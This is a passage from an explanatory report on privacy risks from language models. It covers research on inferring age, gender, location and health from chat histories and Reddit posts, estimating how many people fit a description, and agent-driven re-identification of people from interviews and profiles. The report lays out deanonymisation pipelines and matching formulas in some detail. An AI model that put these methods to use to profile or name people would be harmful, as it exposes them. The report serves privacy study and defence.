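| Share in the Glasgow area | 3% | 25% | 73% |

From "P1" alone, the best guess would be somewhere in Scotland outside Glasgow. The September weekend alone would raise the probability of Glasgow to 48%, and the two cues together raise it to 73%. The guesses are then, from most to least likely, Glasgow, the rest of Scotland and Northern Ireland. As with the diabetes cues, this assumes that the two cues are independent.

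A language model predicts the next words, normally without doing this arithmetic. Its training has made "Glasgow" a likely continuation after cues like these. It can therefore rank its guesses correctly even if the confidence it reports is unreliable.

Monthly blood tests fit several illnesses, so the cue about health leaves more possibilities open. A list of three guesses is therefore useful to an intruder, and it also raises a model's score in tests that accept a correct answer among the three. Such tests have to separate the cue from the attribute behind it. For example, high blood pressure would be an inference from a request for a lower-sodium meal. Huang and colleagues tell their guessing model that "asks for a lower-sodium meal" is not a valid guess, because it only repeats the request.

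If the intruder also asks for the writer's sex, the model will probably answer "female", because most British nurses are women. But a father who works as a doctor could have written the same message.

### Three routes from text to attribute

The profile mixes three kinds of evidence, and each calls for a different kind of protection:

- **Stated facts.** The user says they work nights on a ward. A filter can look for statements like this and delete them.
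- **Facts implied by circumstances.** The September weekend implies a home near Glasgow. To prevent this inference, someone has to know what the phrase means and replace it with something broader, such as "a long weekend".
- **Correlations of style and topic.** The guess that the writer is a woman rests on who usually does this kind of work. Vocabulary, punctuation and favourite subjects can support similar guesses. This evidence is often spread over a whole history, so there may be no single passage to delete.

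People are poor at spotting these cues. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

Inferring attributes from their correlations with style and topic does not require a large model. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, converted more than a million Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained simple classifiers on them. On average, the classifiers did better on every trait tested than guessing the same answer every time. They did best on gender, whether the writer was American and whether the writer was under 25, and somewhat worse on personality.

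The averages are probably too high for Reddit as a whole, because Agarwalla and Sayer first searched for communities and traits where prediction looked promising. They also left in remarks such as "I'm a single male", so part of the success came from stated facts.

### The Reddit experiment of 2023

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made the first broad measurement of how well general-purpose language models infer attributes from real text. In their best-known example, someone complains about always getting stuck at a junction on their commute, waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, which is known for this manoeuvre.

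The main experiment used 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016 in forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The researchers read the profiles and recorded up to eight attributes for each person, including age, location, occupation and income. They also rated how certain they were and how hard each attribute was to work out. They could see which forum a comment came from and look things up online in difficult cases, whereas the models saw only the comments.

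GPT-4 did best of the nine models. Its first guess matched the human label in 85.5% of cases, and at least one of its three guesses matched in 95.2%. It was right about sex in 98% of cases, location in 86% and income in 63%. The human labelling took about 112 hours. The researchers estimate that a model does the job for 1/100 of the cost and in 1/240 of the time.

GPT-4 did better on attributes that people had rated 4 out of 5 for difficulty (84%) than on those rated 3 (78%). The harder group often required people to look something up, such as where a local drink is sold, and GPT-4 could produce many facts of this kind without a search. The easier group depended more on reasoning.

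Running the comments through a commercial tool that deletes names, places, ages and similar details lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 85% to 44% on the easiest attributes, which people often state outright. On the hardest attributes, which a reader has to work out, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%.

GPT-4's 85.5% score shows that it could match a careful human reader on attributes that such a reader could find, not that it could infer 85.5% of everything about these people. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and the researchers were certain enough to include only 1,066 of them, about a quarter. They had read the same comments as the model and could not check their labels with the users.

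In Wang and colleagues' simulated mental health chats, the inference model, GPT-5.4, found evidence for 43% of the attributes. Its first guess was right for 76.5% of those, so it recovered 33% of all attributes. The 76.5% doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-4, because the GPT-4 study used different texts, attributes and answer keys.

Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit data private because it describes real people. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) provides artificial comments instead. Tests of 18 models on these comments led to the same conclusions as tests on the real data.

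### A thousand donated ChatGPT histories

People write Reddit comments for strangers, so the results might not apply to private chats. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested inference on the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The participants, recruited through a crowdworking site, donated their histories in February 2026. A survey and the site's records supplied each person's age, gender and country, so the correct labels did not depend on anyone's reading of the text.

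Zaman and Garimella wanted to know what a model could infer without the facts users had stated about themselves. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model Meta released in December 2024, to flag messages in which users described themselves. For example, it was supposed to flag "I am a single mom of two" but not "How do I pay my loan?"

The model flagged 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages in the donated histories. Work and education made up 25% of the flagged messages and habits 19%, while age made up 1.5% and gender 0.3%. Half of the users revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

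The researchers removed the flagged messages and ignored the assistant's replies. They then asked the same model to guess each user's age bracket, gender and country, with a short explanation before each answer. They first gave the model 5% of the remaining history, then 10%, and so on up to all of it.

This filter handles stated facts but leaves many that are only implied. Its instructions covered age, gender, family roles, religion and background, but not places. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a study of the same donated histories, reports that an earlier automated step had replaced place names with generic tags. Even so, a history written in Portuguese points to Brazil, and a mention of rupees rules Brazil out.

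The filter checked whether a message declared something about the user, whereas the guesser could combine hints from hundreds of messages. The guesser could therefore pick up facts that the filter missed, although Zaman and Garimella argue that using one model for both tasks gives the guesser no advantage. As a result, the study measures implied facts and correlations together, and for country the implied facts probably account for much of the result.

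The study's main score is the weighted F1, which combines precision and recall. For women, precision is the share of users labelled female who are women, and recall is the share of women whom the model labels female. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The weighted F1 is the average of each group's F1, weighted by the group's size. Men made up 66% of the people in the data, so an intruder who labels everyone male gets a precision of 0.66, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.79 for men. F1 for women is 0, so the weighted F1 is 0.66 × 0.79, or 0.52.

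| Attribute | F1, constant guess | F1, first 5% of history | F1, full history | Accuracy, constant guess | Accuracy, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 66% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 40% | 52% |

The result for country is strong on either measure, especially since the model could name any country in the world. For gender, the model was right about 804 people, compared with 697 for an intruder who always guesses "male". That is a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy, which is more modest than the rise in F1 from 0.52 to 0.76. For age, the model barely beat a conventional classifier that Zaman and Garimella trained on word counts, writing style and topics, which scored 0.48.

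The model also needed little text. After the first 5% of a user's history, it had made about three-quarters of its eventual improvement over a constant guess for country, and slightly more for gender. The median user had sent 427 messages by Zaman and Hoque's count, so 5% is about 20 messages, or fewer after filtering. Deleting old chats would therefore do little to hide a user's country or gender from someone who can read even a small part of what remains. Age took longer to infer: for half of the users whose age bracket the model eventually got right, it needed at least 70% of their history before its guess settled.

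More text sometimes made the model less accurate. It correctly placed 94% of Brazilians after reading a quarter of their history, but only 81% after reading all of it.

Search and YouTube histories can also reveal personal attributes. For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers repeated the test on Google searches and YouTube activity. ChatGPT histories gave the best results for age, education and voting preference, while searches on Google or YouTube did better for gender, religion and income. The difference for gender was tiny (0.88 for ChatGPT and 0.90 for Google), and because 82% of this group were men, guessing "man" every time would have scored 0.74.

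### Who is exposed and who is misread

The model's error rates varied widely between groups. With full histories, it correctly identified 89% of men but 50% of women. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, and 56 of the 697 men as women. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It got the country wrong for 5% of Indians, 25% of Nigerians and 47% of Pakistanis.

To find out why, Zaman and Garimella studied 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions:

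- Coding, Linux and finance suggested a man.
- Advanced technical skill suggested someone in the United States or Britain.
- Fluent English without local words or currencies suggested an American.
- Modern software and informal language suggested a young adult.

A model's explanation does not reliably show what produced its answer, so these passages alone would be weak evidence. But most of the errors fit them. Of the 200 users whose country the model got wrong, it placed 113 in the United States or Britain. The published precision figures imply that it placed about 60 others in India, and stereotypes about Western skill or American English cannot explain those errors.

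Some of the model's accuracy may also come from assumptions that happened to fit this group. Two-thirds of the participants were men, so guessing "male" when a history was unclear would usually be correct. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, the same recall rates would give an accuracy of about 70% instead of 76%.

People who fit the assumptions are the most exposed. A young Indian man who asks about Linux may reveal his gender within a few messages, and a model is likely to get his country and age right too. If a 50-year-old Pakistani woman asks the same questions in fluent English, the model is more likely to label her a young American man. Her real attributes stay private, but anyone who uses the profile to target job adverts will treat her as a young American man. Measures that count only correct guesses would class her as safe, like the people falsely labelled diabetic in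 the earlier example.

Zaman and Garimella's participants were younger, more fluent in English and more used to technology than most people in their countries, and the data recorded only two genders. The main results come from just one model, a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B. In a preliminary check on 100 cases per attribute, it did better than three smaller models, with 83% accuracy for country compared with 68% for the smallest. Today's leading models are much stronger and might infer more, though some may refuse to guess. Nobody has published a comparable test of them on histories of this size.

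The evidence on newer models comes from smaller studies. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki and Tahara, 2026), 15 Japanese users of paid ChatGPT asked GPT-5.2 to profile them from their own conversations. The model had to separate facts the users had stated from its own inferences and could answer "Not applicable". The users rated each answer from 1 (not correct) to 6 (correct). About 72% of the model's inferences received a 5 or 6, compared with 76% to 78% of the answers it presented as stated facts, depending on the model version.

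The longer-reasoning version of GPT-5.2 did not infer gender for six of the 15 users, or place of origin for seven, but it inferred personality and values for all of them. Zaman and Garimella's test gave Llama no option to abstain, so the difference between the two models may come from the instructions. An intruder can write instructions that demand an answer. The ratings are also a weak test of personality inferences, because people easily recognise themselves in vague descriptions.

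### Health in conversations

Health is harder to study than country or gender because researchers rarely have users' medical records to check guesses against. The chats simulated by Wang and colleagues avoid this problem, since each simulated user had a known survey record. GPT-5.4 guessed the user's mental health conditions in 234 of the 240 chats, and its first guess was right in 95% of those. In 223 chats it guessed whether the user had received counselling in the past year, and it was right in 92% of them. It guessed occupation in only 108 chats and was right in 65% of them.

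In all but one chat, the model recovered at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes within three guesses, and in 45% it recovered all six. One of these attributes, level of distress, has only three possible values, so only the first guess is informative. The model's first guess was right in 65% of the chats where it guessed the level of distress. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of people at each level, so a random guess would be right 33% of the time.

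Simulated users in serious distress revealed no more than those in mild distress, and longer chats revealed only slightly more than short ones. But all the simulated users had come to talk about feeling low, and the study does not report how well a model could guess from that fact alone. The setting probably accounts for some of the 95%, because it makes anxiety and depression obvious guesses.

Zaman and Hoque used Llama-3.3-70B to measure how often health comes up in real use. The model classified 179,057 conversations from the donated histories and labelled about 21% as containing personal health information. It rated 3.6% as a high or extreme privacy risk because they named a clinic or doctor, included a patient number or revealed a stigmatised condition. The high-risk share was 4.1% for women and 3.4% for men, and was highest in Brazil, at 5.5%.

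The definition of health information is broad. The largest category, about 40% of these conversations, is age, sex or job given as background to a question about health or fitness. Diet, exercise and other habits make up another quarter. Symptoms account for 16%, and stigmatised conditions, including mental and reproductive health, for 8%. The last two categories together make up only about 5% of all conversations.

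Even that figure is uncertain, because the researchers instructed the model to assume that any symptom or drug a user mentioned was the user's own unless the user said otherwise. They checked 200 cases by hand and agreed with the model in 94% of them, but they were checking its labels against their own guidelines and could not find out whether a user who asked about a drug was taking it. The audit therefore measures how often people supply evidence about their health, but not how often a model would infer the right illness from it.

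### What ChatGPT's memory kept

An assistant's memory gathers scattered remarks into short statements about the user, which makes inference easier for anyone who reads them later. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users donated data they had obtained under European privacy law or similar procedures. Only 4% of the entries followed a message with words such as "remember" or "save", and ChatGPT created the rest without a detected request.

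Dash and colleagues then used GPT-4o to rate how well the users' own messages supported each entry. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One weakly supported entry said that the user likes Nirvana, when the user had asked for bands like Nirvana. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to, such as a CV containing the user's name.

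Most of this memory was therefore a selection of what people had said, and perhaps a fifth of it went beyond that. But once an assistant stores an inference, a later reader cannot distinguish it from something the user stated. A guess based on a weak correlation looks like a fact when the reader sees it without the message that would show how uncertain it was.

OpenAI said in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless asked, but Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants. GPT-4o classified 28% of all memory entries as personal data and 7% as belonging to the special categories that European law protects most strictly, such as health and religion. These shares are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators on only 74% of a sample, while the annotators agreed with each other on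 88%.

Zaman and Hoque audited 7,051 memory entries from 766 users and found that a similar share, 95%, were saved without a request. They classified 41% of the entries as health information, whereas Dash and colleagues' figures imply only about 4%. Most of the difference comes from how the two studies define health information. In Zaman and Hoque's audit, 62% of the health entries contain only background such as age, sex or occupation.

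The 41% figure also conflicts with the audit's own risk scores, which rate 82% of entries as general or free of personal health information, so at most 18% contain any.

High or extreme risks appear in 3.6% of memory entries and 3.6% of conversations, so Zaman and Hoque's totals do not support their claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk details. Their examples are better evidence that memory can lose track of when a detail applied. A question about a cough becomes a note that the user has a persistent cough, and the note remains after the cough has gone. Someone who reads it a year later may infer a chronic illness that the user never had.

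Both studies cover an older form of ChatGPT's memory. By September 2026, OpenAI had made a summary the default in place of the list of saved entries. As far as Zaman and Hoque know, users' data exports no longer include the entries, so researchers cannot repeat either study in the same way on the current system.

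## From inferred attributes to a named person

A profile or memory entry can describe a person without naming them, as in "Nurse in Glasgow, one young child, monthly blood tests." Whether an intruder can identify that person depends on how many people in the population share these key variables, and on whether a source that contains names, such as a staff list or a social network, lets the intruder link the description to one of them. Without such a source, the intruder can't name the person even if the description fits only one person in the country. A list of every nurse in Glasgow is also of little use if the description fits 500 of them.

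### Unique in the file and unique in the population

Suppose a statistical office publishes records for a random 10% of a country's residents, and only one record describes a divorced female doctor aged 38. That combination is unique in the sample, but it is unique in the population only if no other resident shares it. Someone who knows such a doctor cannot be sure the record is hers, because it may belong to another doctor with the same attributes.

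An office could report what share of the sample-unique records are also unique in the population, but Skinner and Elliot, in *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Microdata*, argue that this can make a file look safer than it is. If two people in the country share a combination, neither is unique, yet an intruder who matches one of them to the record has an even chance of being right. They propose measuring θ, the probability that a unique match is correct:

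θ = sample-unique records ÷ people in the population who match one of those records.

For example, suppose three records are unique in the sample, and their combinations belong to one, two and two people in the population. Five people match one of these records, and three of those matches are correct, so θ is 60%. Only one of the three records is unique in the population.

An office that has surveyed only a sample does not know the population counts, but Skinner and Elliot show that it can estimate θ from the file. Let π be the share of the population in the sample, and let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of combinations that occur once and twice in the file. Then

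θ ≈ πn₁ ÷ (πn₁ + 2(1 − π)n₂).

If a 10% sample has 1,000 combinations that occur once and 200 that occur twice, the estimate is 100 ÷ (100 + 360), or about 22%. When a small sample contains many pairs, many of the people who look unique in it probably share their combination with someone outside it.

Sampling no longer protects a person if the intruder knows that the person is in the file. *Microdata*, the European handbook's chapter on individual records, treats sample uniqueness as relevant in that case, because the only record that fits must be the person's own. A manager who obtains a company chatbot's logs is in this position if every employee uses the chatbot.

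For free text, uniqueness in the sample is a poor measure of disclosure risk, because almost every message is unique. Statisticians have the same problem with continuous variables such as a firm's turnover. IHSN, a network that advises on household surveys, notes that every record in such data might in theory be unique. It recommends checking how rare a record is among those with similar values, or trying to link it to another source. Researchers who study text similarly estimate how many people fit the facts in a message or try to find the writer.

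The European Data Protection Board also accepts that a record can be unique without enabling anyone to identify the person behind it (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026, *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*). But recognising the same person across several interactions may count as identification even if nobody knows their name. By that standard, a provider that recognised a returning user from their remarks might have identified them without learning their name.

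### Counting the people who fit

Suppose a chatbot user in a city of 1,000,000 residents mentions being a nurse, being 34 and having twins. In this invented city, 1% of residents are nurses, 2% are aged 34 and 1.5% have twins. Multiplying these shares leaves three people. But the calculation assumes that the facts are independent, and they are not. Children and pensioners are residents but not working nurses, so 34-year-olds make up a larger share of nurses than of the whole city. Similarly, a 34-year-old nurse is more likely to have twins than the average resident, who may be a child. If both shares are really 3%, nine people fit:

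| Fact | Share of all residents | People left if facts are independent | Share of the people still left | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Aged 34 | 2% | 200 | 3% | 300 |
| Has twins | 1.5% | 3 | 3% | 9 |

The correct calculation takes each share among the people who fit all the earlier facts:

k = N × P(nurse) × P(34, given nurse) × P(twins, given nurse and 34).

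Here N is the population and k is the expected number of people who fit. Ignoring dependence can also make a person seem harder to identify than they are. If the user had mentioned grandchildren instead of twins, and 20% of residents have grandchildren, simple multiplication would leave 40 people. Hardly any 34-year-old has a grandchild, so the true number might be one. Other facts barely narrow the group. If 90% of nurses are women, learning that the nurse is a woman reduces nine people to about eight, rather than halving the group.

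The result is an expected number and can be less than one, although the writer certainly exists. If every other resident has a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of fitting, the chance that nobody else fits is about 5%. A fourth fact that applies to one in ten of those people would lower the expected number to 0.3 and raise that chance to 74%.

This calculation also assumes that the facts are true. Wang and colleagues' inference model guesses correctly 76.5% of the time. If an intruder relies on three guesses with that accuracy, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 45% of the time. In the remaining cases, the intruder searches a group that does not include the writer.

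*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) connects inference to identity by having a model guess attributes from anonymised synthetic texts, then calculating the risk of re-identification in the US population from its correct guesses. This is a sensible measure of a person's exposure, but a real intruder does not know which guesses are correct and may identify the wrong person.

### BRANCH: estimating k from a text

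Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, automate the calculation with a method called BRANCH. They borrow the letter k from k-anonymity, which requires at least k records in a dataset to share each combination of key variables. BRANCH has no dataset, so it estimates how many people in the world share the facts in a text. One of their examples is a post by a mother who works in tech, lives in the fictional Townsbridge and has no landlord. The method has five steps:

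1. **Find the disclosures.** These are the personal facts in the text, such as a job, a town or an illness.
2. **Put them in order.** The model usually starts with broad facts and moves to specific ones, and prefers an order for which statistics exist. The share of tech workers who are women is easier to find than the share of women who work in tech.
3. **Build a Bayesian network.** This is a map of which facts depend on which others. Having no landlord says little about whether a tech worker in Townsbridge is a mother, so the model drops that connection.
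4. **Estimate each share.** The model turns each step into a question, such as what percentage of Townsbridge's tech workers are mothers. It splits difficult questions into parts. For example, people without a landlord either own their home or live with their parents. If the model has little confidence in an answer, it simplifies the question.
5. **Multiply.** A program multiplies the starting population by the shares to obtain k.

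Zheng and colleagues assembled 220 documents: 130 real Reddit posts, 50 synthetic ones and 40 real conversations with chatbots. Annotators found the facts, looked up statistics and worked out each k by hand. To check this procedure, they applied it to 100 groups whose true size was known, such as the government workers in a city, and were off by 22% on average.

In tests on 66 Reddit posts and the 40 conversations, the best version of BRANCH estimated k to within a factor of five of the annotators' answer about 73% of the time. By this measure, an estimate of 15 people counts as correct when the annotators' answer is three. The same model using only step-by-step reasoning was correct 59% of the time. For the chatbot conversations alone, the figures were 73% and 48%. This is accurate enough to distinguish a remark that fits thousands of people from one that fits a handful, but not to determine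 whether someone is unique.

About a quarter of the errors in ordinary step-by-step reasoning came from treating related facts as independent. In one case, the model multiplied by 10% for social anxiety, although the writer had also mentioned being on the autism spectrum, and about 50% of people on the spectrum have social anxiety. In the worst example, it estimated that 2.5 million people fitted the details in a post when only one did. BRANCH seriously understated the risk in about 12% of cases, compared with 28% for step-by-step reasoning.

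Running BRANCH several times on the same text can help identify estimates that are likely to be wrong. Zheng and colleagues ran a version of it five times on each Reddit post. The estimates were right for 86% of the posts where the runs broadly agreed, but for only 49% of those where the runs varied widely.

The tests were easier than real use in two ways. The researchers gave the model the list of disclosures, so they did not test whether it could find them. No document contained more than about ten personal facts, whereas a user history may contain hundreds, many of them outdated or about someone else.

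Even a correct k of 1 does not mean that a stranger can name the writer. Zheng and colleagues assume an intruder who may know the particular circumstances described in the post. If someone describes a row at their sister's wedding, the guests may recognise them, but no public database records such rows. BRANCH therefore estimates how many people in the population match the post, but not whether any source that lists names could be used to identify the writer.

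### Linking a description to a name

Statisticians use the term record linkage for matching attributes to a named person. *Assessing disclosure risk for record linkage* describes an intruder who compares a file of known people with published records, using the key variables that both contain. In the best-known attack of this kind, published in 2008, Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public reviews by named users of the film site IMDb.

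Their method gives every candidate a score in which rare matches count more than common ones, and accepts the best candidate only if it stands out from the next. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, adapted it to professional profiles with the formula

similarity = total weight of shared facts ÷ total weight of all facts in either profile.

The weight of a fact is 1 ÷ log(1 + c), where c is the number of people in the data it applies to. A school that ten of them attended therefore counts almost four times as much as a city where 10,000 of them live.

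Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether AI agents could identify a person's record without a purpose-built formula. They gave an agent a few slightly altered ratings from one Netflix user and asked it to find that user's record among 1,000. With eight ratings, the classical method and both models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, succeeded at least 97% of the time. With only two, GPT-5 found 79% of the records, the classical method 56% to 60%, depending on its settings, and Claude 4.5 53%. An agent can therefore match records without a specialist, but it does not always outperform the classical method.

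The classical method suits film ratings because both datasets have the same columns, but conversations do not share columns with the profiles they are compared to. One person may tell a chatbot about "keeping the kidney machines going" and call themselves a renal technologist on LinkedIn. A formula that compares entries will find no match, but a language model can recognise that both phrases describe the same job.

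### Extract, search, reason and calibrate

Lermen and colleagues divide linkage into four stages, each of which can use a language model:

1. **Extract.** A model reads everything an account has posted and summarises what it reveals about the person.
2. **Search.** Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The closest candidates form a shortlist.
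3. **Reason.** A model compares the shortlisted candidates in detail and picks the most likely one or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The attacker ranks the proposed matches by confidence and keeps only those above a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold gives fewer names but more correct ones.

Their main test started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew the correct answers because these users had linked to LinkedIn from their forum pages, and they removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. Precision here refers to the proposed matches, and recall to the 987 people:

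| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at 99% precision comes from the reasoning stage. The search can find people with similar careers, and the reasoning stage can then rule out someone who graduated in the wrong year. The 45.1% recall figure deserves some caution, because a separate analysis in the same study gives 33.0% for the same pool and precision.

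The classical method, which scored 0.1%, worked from a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as programming languages and employers, and ranked the right account first for only 5.1% of people. Ko and colleagues' results show that the same approach works well on data that suit it. The comparison with language models therefore shows how much they add when the evidence is ordinary prose.

In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave an agent a written profile of each of 338 Hacker News users, without names or direct identifiers, and let it search the web. It correctly named 226 of them (67%) and gave 25 wrong names, for a precision of 90%. It abstained in about a quarter of cases. An agent did less well on 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, correctly naming nine (25%), again with 90% precision. Many of those users had discussed software jobs in general terms without mentioning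 an employer or a project.

Accounts are much easier to match when they share more material. Lermen and colleagues also split the comments of each of 9,781 Reddit users into those from a general film forum and those from more specialised ones. They then tried to match the two halves using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

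### Selection bias, larger pools and people who are not there

Everyone in the LinkedIn tests had once published the link that the attack had to recover. Lermen and colleagues admit that such people may never have cared about anonymity and that their profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Removing direct identifiers does not correct for this, because the profiles still included employers, universities and the names of colleagues, which a more careful user might never have mentioned. The 67% therefore applies to open and professionally visible people, and the share among all users is probably much lower.

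Lermen and colleagues argue that the bias affects recall but not the rate of false matches, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about an average profile. Even if that is true, precision does not carry over, because it also depends on how many of the people sought are in the pool at all. They give the formula themselves:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

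In this formula, π is the share of people sought who have a match in the pool. Among people with a match, T is the share the attack matches correctly and M is the share it matches to the wrong candidate. F is the share of people without a match for whom the attack proposes one anyway.

An invented attack has T at 40%, M at 1% and F at 2%. If everyone sought is in the pool, 98% of the proposed matches are correct. The figure falls to 68% if one in ten is in the pool, and to 17% if one in 100 is, although T, M and F stay the same. In the last case, false matches outnumber correct ones for the same reason that most users who showed the first diabetes cue did not have the condition.

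An attacker can compensate with a stricter threshold. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match, their attack would find about 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. This estimate is weaker than it sounds because the test included only about 5,000 people who had no match. The estimated precision could be that high only if the attack falsely matched none of them at the strictest threshold. By the formula above, a single false match would have reduced it to about 4%.

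A larger pool also makes the search harder, because more people resemble the target. For the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision changed as follows:

| Candidates | All four stages | Extract and search only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

With all four stages, each tenfold increase in the pool lowers performance by about nine percentage points. This decline is much slower than a simple count of matches would suggest, since a pool ten times as large contains about ten times as many people who fit any fixed set of facts. The reason is probably that many of these users had revealed far more than was needed to single them out. The last two rows assume that the trend continues well beyond the tested pools, so they indicate little more than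 that the attack would not suddenly stop working.

### Re-identifying interview transcripts

In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. It had removed some identifying details, but a day after publication Li told the company that some participants were still identifiable. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) covers the 125 interviews with scientists, which opened with a request to describe a recent research project.

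Project descriptions make good key variables because few people have worked on the same narrow problem with the same method, and journals publish the results under the authors' names. Li used a model to pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, had an agent with web search look for the publications, and checked the most confident matches by hand. Matches for six of the 24 interviews passed this check. The interviewer's follow-up questions contributed to the exposure by drawing out details that together pointed to one project.

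Finding the paper an interviewee discussed does not always identify the interviewee. Some of the six interviewees had discussed a thesis, which has one author. A paper with five authors leaves five candidates until a detail in the interview, such as who ran the experiments, narrows them down.

Lermen and colleagues applied their own agent to 33 of the scientists' interviews. It named 11 people. The researchers rejected two of the matches because the transcripts contradicted the profiles the agent had found, and judged the other nine correct. Li found six matches but selected fewer interviews, so the success rates are almost the same (27% and 25%). As shares of all 125 scientists, the matches are 7% and 5%. Neither study had a list of the scientists' real identities, so these figures depend on the researchers' judgement. Ko and colleagues also found six matches, but neither they nor Li published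 names, so it is unclear whether these are the same six people.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. In the first pass, a model confidently named a person for 61 of them. After repeated runs and a second method, 43 matches remained, or 3.4% of all interviews. A match generally counted only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs. This removes random errors but would keep a mistake that the model makes consistently. Matches were more common among scientists than in the other professions.

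Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had publicly answered questions about themselves on Reddit, so the correct identities were known. The most successful models named 47% to 48% of these people. Counting only confident guesses, the models identified 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, subject and publications together often identify one person, whereas many actors share the credits for a film. Wen and Li warn against treating these results as an estimate for the general population, because they chose people who had already put information about themselves online.

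Three models also named 15% to 28% of the 822 people without searching the web. The model itself can therefore serve as the named source in record linkage, because its training data included public pages about some people. An intruder who wants to link a statistical office's data has to obtain an external file. That requirement does not protect well-known people from a language model, because anyone who uses the model already has access to the information about them.

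### Ordinary searches and chats

Most people have not published a thesis, and the best large test of less prominent people found a far lower rate of identification. Under an EU law, Google's parent company, Alphabet, has to share anonymised search data with competitors. D'Entremont and colleagues tested a sample of these data. They started with 98,501 named people who had taken part in events such as conferences and races, built a profile of each from public sources, and tried to find that person's searches. Google then checked the suspected matches and confirmed them for about 93 people, or 0.094% of the targets.

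This rate is about 700 times lower than the 67% for Hacker News users, but the tests differ in many ways. The search data had already been anonymised, search queries are shorter than forum posts, and some targets may have had no searches in the sample. The researchers also assumed that filters for names and other direct identifiers worked well. On the other hand, they did not choose people who had linked their own accounts, and Google could check the matches against its records. Chatbot users write more than people who search, but most have published less about themselves than the Hacker News users had, so neither rate is a good estimate for them.

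The evidence from real chatbot conversations consists of one confirmed case. Ko and colleagues took 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own research group, selected 30 that raised privacy concerns, and masked names, email addresses and file paths. An agent that received all 30 correctly named one member of the group. It used affiliation and rough location to find a broad set of candidates, job and research topic to reduce this to a small set, and references to publications to narrow it to a few people. Only one of them had a career that matched the dates mentioned in the chats.

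The agent identified one person from 30 conversations, but this is not a rate of one in 30 people, because the group had no more than 12 possible users and some may have written several conversations. The person was also a researcher with a public record. For most of the other conversations, the agent could narrow the writer down only to a broad group. As with the two diabetes cues, no single remark identified the person, so a check of each message on its own would have passed every one.

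Once an intruder can name the person behind a history, everything else in it is linked to that person. Ko and colleagues describe this effect in search logs that AOL released in 2006. An agent identified ten people from 40 histories, which were chosen for their repeated references to places, jobs or interests. The identifying clues were often about work and local life, but the same logs could also contain searches about illness, debt or a family crisis. Similarly, someone who identifies the Glasgow nurse from her ward and her child's school does not need to infer that she has monthly blood tests, because she has already mentioned them.

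## Who the intruder is and what they know

A colleague could recognise the Glasgow nurse from a few of her messages, but a stranger would have to search for her and might not think it worth the trouble. Statistical offices therefore describe the intruder before they calculate any risk. Hundepool and colleagues call this description a disclosure scenario. It covers what information the intruder could have and how they would use it to identify someone.

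### How statistical offices describe an intruder

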